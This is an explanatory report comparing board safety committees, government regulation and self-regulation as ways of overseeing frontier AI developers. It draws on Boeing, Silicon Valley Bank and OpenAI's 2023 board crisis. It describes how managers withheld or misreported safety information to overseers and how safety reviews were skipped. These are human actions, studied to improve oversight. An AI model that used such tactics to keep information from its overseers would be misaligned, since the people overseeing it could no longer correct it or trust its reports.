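# Board Safety Committees, Government Regulation and Self-Regulation in the Oversight of Frontier AI

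## Board committees, regulators and voluntary rules: what each is

A board safety committee is a small group of company directors who oversee how an artificial intelligence (AI) developer tests, secures and releases its frontier models. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Governments can also oversee developers by imposing binding rules, and developers can make voluntary promises about their own conduct.

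On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which combined these arrangements in one document. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord created no legal requirement. In December the companies agreed on dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to have its internal team and auditor by 31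 December 2026 and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. Company law and each company's own rules determine what such a committee can do.

### Directors, managers and committees

Delaware's company law is the usual reference point in the United States because so many companies incorporate there. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, concentrates on the state for that reason. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of shares can usually remove them with or without cause. The board hires and fires the chief executive and other senior officers, who make up management.

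Management runs the company from day to day. At an AI developer, it decides which tests to run on a model, who runs them and when to release the model. Directors mostly have other jobs and meet a few times a year, so they have more authority than the chief executive but know far less about what is happening inside the company. Delaware law allows for this gap by protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Directors must still read those reports critically, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language account.

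A board can delegate part of its work to a committee, which under the Delaware Code may consist of a single director. The committee can exercise nearly all the board's powers, but only to the extent that the board's resolution or the company's bylaws allow, and it cannot change the bylaws. Two companies' safety committees can therefore have very different powers. One may be able to halt a release on its own authority, while another can only give written advice.

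A committee may have the power to advise, approve or veto. If it only advises, management may go ahead regardless of its opinion. If its approval is required, management cannot release anything until the committee agrees. If it has a veto, management can proceed unless the committee objects. The difference between approval and veto matters a good deal when directors are poorly informed, because an approval rule forces management to bring the decision to them, whereas a committee with a veto has to find out about a decision before it can block it.

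Few developers had given their boards much of a role by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers, their published rules on which capabilities they test for and which safeguards follow. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less for oversight by a board-level risk committee, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over releases. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for leaving final decisions to the board or its risk committee, which is an approval power. OpenAI also scored 90%, for letting its Safety and Security Committee review decisions and its board reverse them, which is closer to a veto. Anthropic scored 25%. Its board approved the framework and received reports on models, but had no designated risk committee.

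### What directors owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. Directors owe the company and its shareholders loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company rather than for oneself. It includes a duty to monitor, which requires directors to set up a reporting system for central risks and heed its warnings. Care means becoming properly informed before deciding. Delaware Corporate Law explains that under the "business judgment rule", a court will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflicting interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Directors breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, and a company's charter can free them from paying damages even then. Shareholders would therefore struggle to win a suit against directors who studied a worrying test result and approved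 the launch anyway.

An independent director does not work for the company and has no tie to it or its managers that would be likely to sway their judgement. Independence makes it easier to say no to a chief executive, but independent directors usually know less. Limited knowledge of AI is a problem for boards generally. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (Maciejko, de Jong, Samila and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which two-thirds of directors said their boards did not know enough about AI, and another in which only 26% discussed it at every meeting. Those boards mostly oversee companies that use AI. Directors of companies that develop it presumably know more, though they also have harder questions to answer.

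Some developers have changed whom their directors serve. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a for-profit company, usually through the power to choose its directors. The nonprofit's own directors serve a stated mission. They have no shareholders to sue them, so state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a nonprofit parent that appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC.

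A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. A separate subchapter of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named purpose. No court had ruled on these duties until July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by shareholders of a private PBC. The company had needed money, and a special committee of its board had negotiated a financing that would raise two other investors' stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, reported two holdings that bear on AI. The first is that PBC directors need not simply seek the best price for shareholders,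 even in a sale of control. The second is that the law protects directors' balancing decisions if those decisions are informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve them.

Directors on a safety committee could therefore hold back a profitable model because it was dangerous and have little to fear from shareholders, but the same protection would cover them if they weighed the danger and released it. The people at risk cannot enforce the balance. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe outsiders no duty merely because the company's conduct affects them, and only holders of at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over the balance. In an unlisted company worth $300 billion, 2% is $6 billion of stock.

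The underlying problem is a conflict of interest. A developer that releases a model gains revenue and keeps up with its rivals, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who aren't its customers. Economists call this an externality. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied the problem after the accord was signed, saying "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He is partly right, since lawsuits and lost customers make some kinds of harm expensive for the developer too. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, and the most feared harms from frontier models, such as help with biological weapons, could cost the public far more than that.

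### Regulation, self-regulation and the form in between

Externalities are one of the standard reasons for regulation. *Regulation and Regulatory Processes* (Coglianese and Kagan, 2007) defines regulation as rules backed by consequences, aimed at preventing misconduct by businesses and other organisations, and enforced mainly by specialised government agencies. The threat of a penalty is meant to align a company's interests with everyone else's. The best-known weakness of regulation is capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. A new rule costs a few companies a great deal and benefits millions of people slightly, so the companies are much better organised to fight it. Coglianese and Kagan did not think capture explained all regulation, though. Governments have passed many consumer and environmental rules that industry did not want.

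Self-regulation is a looser term. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) applies it to everything from private arrangements without legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. In the narrower sense that fits most AI promises, it means rules that a company or industry sets for itself and can change without anyone's permission. The White House accord is an example, even though the president signed it. Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and Trump called it "morally binding". An industry can also set up a common body. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in an essay and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority,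 which polices American stockbrokers.

An industry can sometimes inspect itself more thoroughly than the government does. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who interviewed more than 200 senior executives, collected some of the evidence in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). The stockbrokers' association of the time inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while government inspectors reached 5.5% of the dealers outside the association the following year. (The association worked under a federal statute, so it was not purely voluntary.) At one drug factory in Australia, three inspectors from the parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the health department sent one person for one day a year, with advance warning. Insiders also know where to look for violations. But companies that are more capable of policing themselves are, in Braithwaite's words, "not necessarily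 more willing" to do so. A voluntary programme will stop violations that lose the company money and some that pay only in the short term, but companies will commonly ignore advice that would reduce their long-term profits.

A board safety committee is separate from both regulation and self-regulation. Like a voluntary promise, it is internal to the company, which can often change the committee's powers later. But its members have legal duties of their own, and they can overrule the chief executive if the board has given them that authority. Unlike a regulator, they cannot fine or prosecute anyone, and they owe their loyalty to the company whose product they are judging.

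Braithwaite proposed a further form that combines public and private rules. The state requires each company to write rules suited to its own risks. After the public has had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company then sets up an independent compliance group to enforce them, and government inspectors spend most of their time checking that group instead of the factory floor. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. If management overrules the compliance group, the group's director must tell the agency or face criminal liability.

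Later writers call the broader group of such schemes meta-regulation, and Coglianese (2020) asked in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* whether it works at all. One drawback is delay. Braithwaite cited figures for nuclear power plants in 1973, when a construction permit took six months on average if only the applicant took part and 29 months if an objector had full standing. Even a fraction of that delay would affect a developer that releases several models a year.

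### A failed test one week before launch

These forms of oversight differ in accountability, information flow and enforcement. Accountability concerns whom the overseer must explain its decisions to, and whether that person can impose consequences. Information flow covers what the overseer learns, from whom, how soon, and whether it can check what it is told. Enforcement is the means of making a company act or stop, and of penalising it if it does not comply.

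A hypothetical developer plans to launch a model in a week when its testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, and building them would take two months. A rival is about to release a similar model.

If the company is bound only by its own voluntary commitments, the testers report the result to their manager, and the chief executive hears about it within days. The company doesn't have to tell anyone outside. The chief executive can postpone the launch, but can also launch on time after ordering a second test or amending the safety framework. Outsiders find out if the company publishes the result, an employee leaks it or someone uses the model to do harm, and the penalty for the company is mostly embarrassment.

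Much depends on how information reaches a board safety committee. If everything passes through management, directors may be told before a launch only that one result is "under review", or hear nothing until a meeting the following month. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a team of internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, but warns that senior management can capture such a team. Even if the committee hears in time, its influence depends on its formal powers. If it can only advise, the chief executive may launch over its objections. If the launch needs its approval, it can stop the launch by doing nothing, whereas a veto has to be used before the launch. The directors answer to whoever appoints them, which in an ordinary company means shareholders, who may want the launch to go ahead.

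Under regulation, when the agency learns of a model's test results depends on what the law makes the developer report. If the model needs a licence, the company must submit its results and wait for the agency's approval before launch. If the law only requires a report after something has gone wrong, the agency may learn of the test weeks after the launch, and can then fine the company or, if the law allows, order it to withdraw the model. Inspectors also depend on what staff choose to tell them. An American drug executive told Braithwaite that the company instructed staff to answer only the questions government inspectors asked and volunteer nothing. However, the agency is accountable to elected politicians and the courts, which gives the people at risk some influence over it.

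In the mixed form, the chief executive cannot rewrite the framework on Thursday, because the agency has approved it. The head of compliance orders a halt. If the chief executive overrules the order, the head of compliance must tell the agency, which could then know before the weekend. Launching anyway would be an offence. In Braithwaite's outline the agency responds with closer scrutiny and prosecution, so it would need an additional power to issue immediate orders if it were to stop the launch by Monday. Braithwaite also mentioned a weaker version, in which the head of compliance reports to the board or a committee of outside directors instead of the agency. The committee in the example would then have a few days and a reliable account of the test, but the agency might still not know about the problem.

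## Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank: board committees working beside a regulator

At both Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the board of directors and a federal regulator oversaw the same risks. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. SVB had a risk committee, because federal rules required one, but the bank still collapsed in March 2023. Both boards are unusually well documented because shareholders obtained Boeing's board papers for a lawsuit, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, released its confidential letters to SVB after the bank failed.

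### What a shareholder has to prove

The duty to monitor comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, an American healthcare company. Caremark had pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and paid about $250 million in fines and compensation. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments. William Allen, the chief judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he wrote that directors could be liable for failing to monitor the company.

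The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006. A shareholder can win by showing that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system for a central risk, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence isn't enough. A company's charter cannot free directors from paying damages for bad faith.

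Most of these suits fail before anyone testifies. The claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. To sue on the company's behalf, shareholders must first convince a judge that at least half the directors could not make that decision fairly, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must do this with specific facts, before they can demand the company's internal messages. Delaware lets them inspect some company records, so complaints usually rest on board minutes. In 2025 the state narrowed that right, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. A board that met, heard a report on the risk and recorded it in the minutes will therefore usually win, even if the report was poor. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory" in company law, and lawyers' notes such as Sidley's *Delaware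 Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* still quote the phrase.

Shareholders' prospects improved in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about contaminated ice cream. Blue Bell Creameries, a privately held company, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015 that killed three people. It recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received worrying test results and inspection reports, but the minutes showed no sign that they had told the board. Blue Bell replied that it followed food safety regulations and had paid outside auditors to inspect its plants.

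The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed a lower court's dismissal of the suit, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The court reasoned that managers' compliance with regulations did not show that the directors had tried to monitor food safety themselves. According to Sidley, courts then applied the ruling to a drug company that had broken federal drug rules and to an auto parts company that had failed to monitor its financial reporting. In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to senior officers within their own areas of responsibility, so a head of safety who kept a serious warning from the board could also face a suit.

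### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

The crashes killed 346 people, 189 on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's shareholders sued the directors, and on 7 September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed their main claim to go ahead. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) described the decision as one of a series in which product-safety disasters exposed independent directors to personal liability.

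At that stage Zurn had to accept the shareholders' version of events, which rested largely on the board's own papers. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee oversaw risk but didn't regularly take up safety. The full board had no fixed schedule for discussing safety, didn't require managers to report on it, and had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. Zurn also treated the Lion Air crash as a warning that the directors had ignored. They held their first call about it more than three weeks later, with attendance optional, and accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed within five months of the Lion Air crash.

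Boeing's directors settled the case before trial in November 2021 for $237.5 million, admitting no wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the full amount to the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety. The settlement was very large for a suit of this kind, but it was less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion that Boeing had agreed to pay that January to resolve a criminal charge over the same aircraft.

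The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had more power than any board committee, because no new airliner can carry passengers until the agency certifies its design. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Congress lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the certification work. For the 737 MAX, the agency delegated a growing share of that work to Boeing, including the safety assessment of the flight-control software. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn what the change meant. In the 2021 criminal settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need.

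The FAA and the board therefore both depended on what Boeing's managers and engineers chose to tell them, so having two overseers protected the public less than it appeared to.

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, and the company set up a new safety organisation to supply the committee with information. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off, though nobody died. Investigators found that factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing could not produce a record of the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had given its factory workers inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA had been ineffective at finding and correcting the company's repeated failures to keep such records.

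The accident shows how far a directors' committee can be from the work it oversees, though not how many other accidents the committee prevented. Nobody had written down the repair, so no report could have told the directors about it. The FAA also responded much faster than the courts had. It grounded the affected aircraft within a day, and 19 days after the accident it capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. The shareholders' suit had taken nearly three years from the second crash to the court's approval of the settlement.

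### The risk committee at Silicon Valley Bank

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* requires American banking groups with average assets of $100 billion or more to have a board committee that approves their risk policies and deals only with risk. The chair must not have worked for the group in the previous three years, and at least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The committee must meet at least quarterly, keep records of its decisions and approve the group's plan for raising cash in an emergency.

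The rule also requires the group to appoint a chief risk officer, who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive and whose pay must not reward overly optimistic assessments of risk. The officer resembles the compliance director in Braithwaite's proposal, but has to report problems to the committee rather than to the government.

SVB mainly served technology and life sciences companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these companies deposited money, most of it above the deposit insurance limit. The bank put much of that money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began withdrawing. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, for a combined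 total of about 85% of deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

SVB's committee was active and strong on paper. It had seven members in 2023 and could hire and dismiss the chief risk officer, according to Fortune (2023). Legal Dive reported from the company's annual filing that the committee's meetings more than doubled to 18 in 2022. That is over four times the legal minimum.

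In a letter to the directors dated 31 May 2022, however, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's regulator wrote that the committee had never met the chief risk officer without other managers present and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge that officer's performance. They also wrote that the board lacked members with relevant experience of risk management at large institutions and had not challenged managers enough on their risk reports. After the bank collapsed, ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reported that Clifford Rossi, an outsider who had been chief risk officer of a Citigroup lending business, saw the same lack of expertise on the committee.

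Managers also kept bad news from the committee. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review found that their updates to the board did not properly highlight the shortage of ready cash until November 2022. SVB had repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a rush of withdrawals since that July, and managers had switched to less demanding assumptions. The bank had also exceeded the board's limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 managers addressed the breach by changing the model's assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. Executives' bonuses depended on short-term profits and shareholder returns, not on any measure of risk.

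The chief risk officer left that month, and SVB didn't fill the post until December. A committee of senior risk officers ran the department in the meantime, but many of them were new. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the same review, supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation of the risk committee rule but decided not to because the bank was looking for a replacement.

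Supervisors knew a great deal about SVB's weaknesses. They had issued 54 formal findings to the group since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed, about triple the number at similar banks. Yet they rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 and made their first downgrade in August 2022. That downgrade created a presumption that they would take enforcement action. On 1 December 2022 the team assigned to the bank warned senior Fed officials that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, 12.5% of their total balances. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its weaknesses, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

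Staffing is part of the explanation. The Federal Reserve found that its supervision workforce shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. About eight people supervised SVB until early 2021. The Fed then approved a team of 20, but only 15 were in place by December 2022. Staff also told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021, supervisors dropped a planned enforcement action over the bank's information technology because they thought policymakers would not support it. SVB's strong profits also made a harsh rating harder to defend.

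Accounts differ on whether the rules or their enforcement failed. In its review, the Fed partly blamed a 2018 law and its own decisions to loosen its standards. Raising the threshold for its stricter supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion of assets delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued instead that supervisors knew SVB was breaking standards that already applied to it and failed to enforce them. The Fed's review supports the witness's account for the final months, because the Fed called the failed cash tests a violation that should have led to an order for immediate action. Looser rules explain more of what went wrong in the earlier years, when SVB was growing fastest and its supervisors were spending fewer hours on it.

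An obvious weakness of the review is that the Fed was judging itself. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* acknowledges that internal staff carried out the review quickly and with a limited scope. In March 2026, the Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced that it had hired an outside reviewer and called the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder (2026), in *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). In a separate study, the Fed's inspector general recommended that supervisors weigh forward-looking risks as well as current financial results (Federal Reserve OIG (2023), in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank*).

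Depositors and shareholders couldn't make up for the supervisors' slowness because they didn't know about the findings. Letters from bank supervisors are confidential, and directors who disclose one without permission can face criminal penalties. The supervisors sent their warnings to the same people whose performance they were criticising.

### Does weak regulation also weaken board liability?

Shareholders have mostly won rulings like *Marchand* in industries with detailed safety or reporting laws, which suggests that the duty to monitor depends on regulation. The business judgment rule does not cover breaking the law for profit, so by far the easiest way to show bad faith is with evidence that directors knew their company was doing so. Shareholders are less likely to find such evidence in an industry with few government rules, because its directors have fewer rules to ignore.

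Two dismissals support this argument. In 2009 the Court of Chancery threw out a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about risky mortgages, because the duty to monitor did not make them liable for misjudging a business risk. In 2022 it dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into US government agencies. The court accepted that cybersecurity was central to the company's business. But the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law, and its board had assigned cybersecurity to committees. Those committees had not reported to the full board about cybersecurity for more than two years, which the court considered poor oversight but not bad faith. SolarWinds is probably the closest precedent for an AI developer, because it was a software company subject to few binding security rules and had a committee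 responsible for the risk.

In *Marchand*, the court stressed that Blue Bell made a single product and could not survive if customers thought it unsafe. The decision did not depend on a breach of food safety law, and a board has to make some effort to monitor a risk of that kind whatever the regulations require. Zurn reasoned similarly about aircraft safety at Boeing. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend heavily on one kind of product, so directors who received no reports on the safety of their models would be taking a considerable legal risk even without an AI statute.

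This reply works when a board has done nothing. It works much less well once the board has a committee and a few pages of minutes, because shareholders must then prove that directors knowingly ignored a warning. A regulator's letter identifying a violation is strong evidence of that, while a worrying test result is weaker because managers can describe it as preliminary. Without binding rules, the duty therefore gives companies a good reason to set up a safety committee but little reason to make it effective. Laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act could change this by giving AI developers specific duties that they could violate.

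Regulation also affects how much these suits can recover. Damages compensate the company for its own losses, such as fines, recalls and payments to victims. If the law imposes no penalty and victims cannot trace their injuries to the company, the company has lost little, so its shareholders have little to recover. Banking law also lets the government sue directors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures deposits and takes over failed banks, including their legal claims. In January 2025 it sued 17 former SVB executives and directors, alleging gross negligence among other breaches. But lawmakers complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that three years after the collapse the Fed itself had not held the bank's executives accountable.

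### Studies of bank risk committees

The best-known statistical evidence on whether such committees work comes from banks. For *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), René Stulz, James Tompkins and colleagues studied American banks before and after a 2010 law required many of them to have a risk committee. They found that setting up a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They also interviewed people involved in the committees' work, and argued that a committee's purpose is to keep a bank at the level of risk its board has chosen, which may be high. A committee could therefore do its job well without making the bank safer.

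The authority of the people who report to the committee seems to matter more. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) rates the strength of risk management at large American banks between 1995 and 2010, based on the chief risk officer's rank and pay and the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks performed better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of to the chief executive.

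Neither result proves cause and effect, because cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Still, both fit what happened at SVB, where the committee met often but the officer who should have informed it had little standing and then left. All three studies measure risks and losses at the banks themselves, so they provide little evidence about harm to outsiders, which is the main worry with frontier AI.

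### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

Bank supervisors and aviation engineers have decades of experience with the failures they are trying to prevent. SVB's own test measured its cash shortfall, and the law defined what a shortfall meant. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon leave much more room for argument about how the test was done and how the result compares with real use. An AI developer's committee can follow every procedure in the banking rule and still not know which test result should lead it to stop a release.

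AI development also moves faster than bank supervision or aircraft certification. SVB had more than a year between reaching $100 billion in assets and having to meet the stricter standards, and its supervisors then spent seven months drafting an agreement. An AI developer may release several models in that time. Aircraft certification takes years, which at least gives the FAA time to ask questions.

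A crash or a bank run also becomes public within hours and is plainly connected to one company. Boeing's customers, insurers and shareholders all had reasons to punish it. Misuse of an AI model may never come to light, or investigators may be unable to tell which company's model contributed. In either case, there would be no lawsuit in which to examine the board's minutes.

An AI safety committee that can stop a model's release, as OpenAI's can, knows roughly when to ask for evidence, because each release is a single, scheduled decision. The committees at Boeing and SVB lacked this practical advantage. The danger at SVB built up through years of ordinary investment decisions, and the missing bolts were one mistake in a factory that made dozens of aircraft a month. An AI committee also lacks the advantage for risks that arise before release, such as theft of a model or its use inside the company,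 because these come from daily work, much as the risks at Boeing and SVB did.

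## OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023: oversight without reliable information

In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI's directors had no safety committee, but they had more legal freedom to act than the directors of Boeing or SVB. Because OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit, they had no shareholders to answer to, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, at any time. They announced his dismissal on 17 November 2023. Four days later they agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

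Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI whose company xAI competes with it. He sued in 2024 over OpenAI's shift towards profit, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was acting out of resentment and a wish to damage a competitor, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Some witnesses also had reasons to dislike Altman or favour Musk. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But all three testified under oath, and Mira Murati, an executive who said she had wanted Altman to stay, supported part of their testimony.

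### What the directors knew about releases

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had communicated with it about the release (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*). They objected to the lack of notice, not to Altman breaking a rule that required the board's approval.

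Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in 2024 that ChatGPT had begun as a research project and used a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the launch on safety grounds, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the directors.

The directors' information about safety reviews was a more serious problem. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, reviewed models before release through a joint committee called the Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from the board of directors. In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street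 Journal.

Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. One director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended (Windows Central, citing the Journal's reporting). Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's team preparing for more advanced AI, told the court that Microsoft had released the model through Bing. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to get used to following its safety procedures before the technology became more powerful (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*).

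Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures multiple times, so the directors could hardly tell how well the procedures worked or what to change (Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024)). She also said that Altman had presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund (*What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*). Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, which held $175 million.

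### Murati's deposition

In a recorded deposition played to jurors on 6 May 2026, Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she made sure the model went through the review anyway, to be safe. Questions put to another witness indicate that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023.

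The safety review took place only because Murati, an executive, doubted what Altman, the chief executive, had told her and asked her colleague Kwon. A director who heard the same thing from Altman would have had little reason to call Kwon. The evidence is limited to Murati's recollection of two conversations, and she described the difference between the two accounts as "misalignment", which might include a misunderstanding. She also called her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

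### A memo the directors did not check

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. By autumn 2023, after several departures, six directors remained: Altman, Sutskever, the chairman Greg Brockman, and the independent directors Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

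Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He sent the three directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Sutskever said that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

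Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her information with others. Asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He never asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. He had heard third-hand the claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job. The memo suggested people the board might want to talk to, but he did not recall discussing this with the directors.

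The directors had therefore gone from relying on Altman to relying largely on Murati. She later repeated the claim about the legal department under oath, but in 2023 the directors could not have known how well her evidence would withstand scrutiny. They had no equivalent of a bank's chief risk officer, and executives who wanted to warn them did so in secret.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

The board voted on Thursday 16 November to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. It announced this on Friday, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, according to Fortune's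 *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

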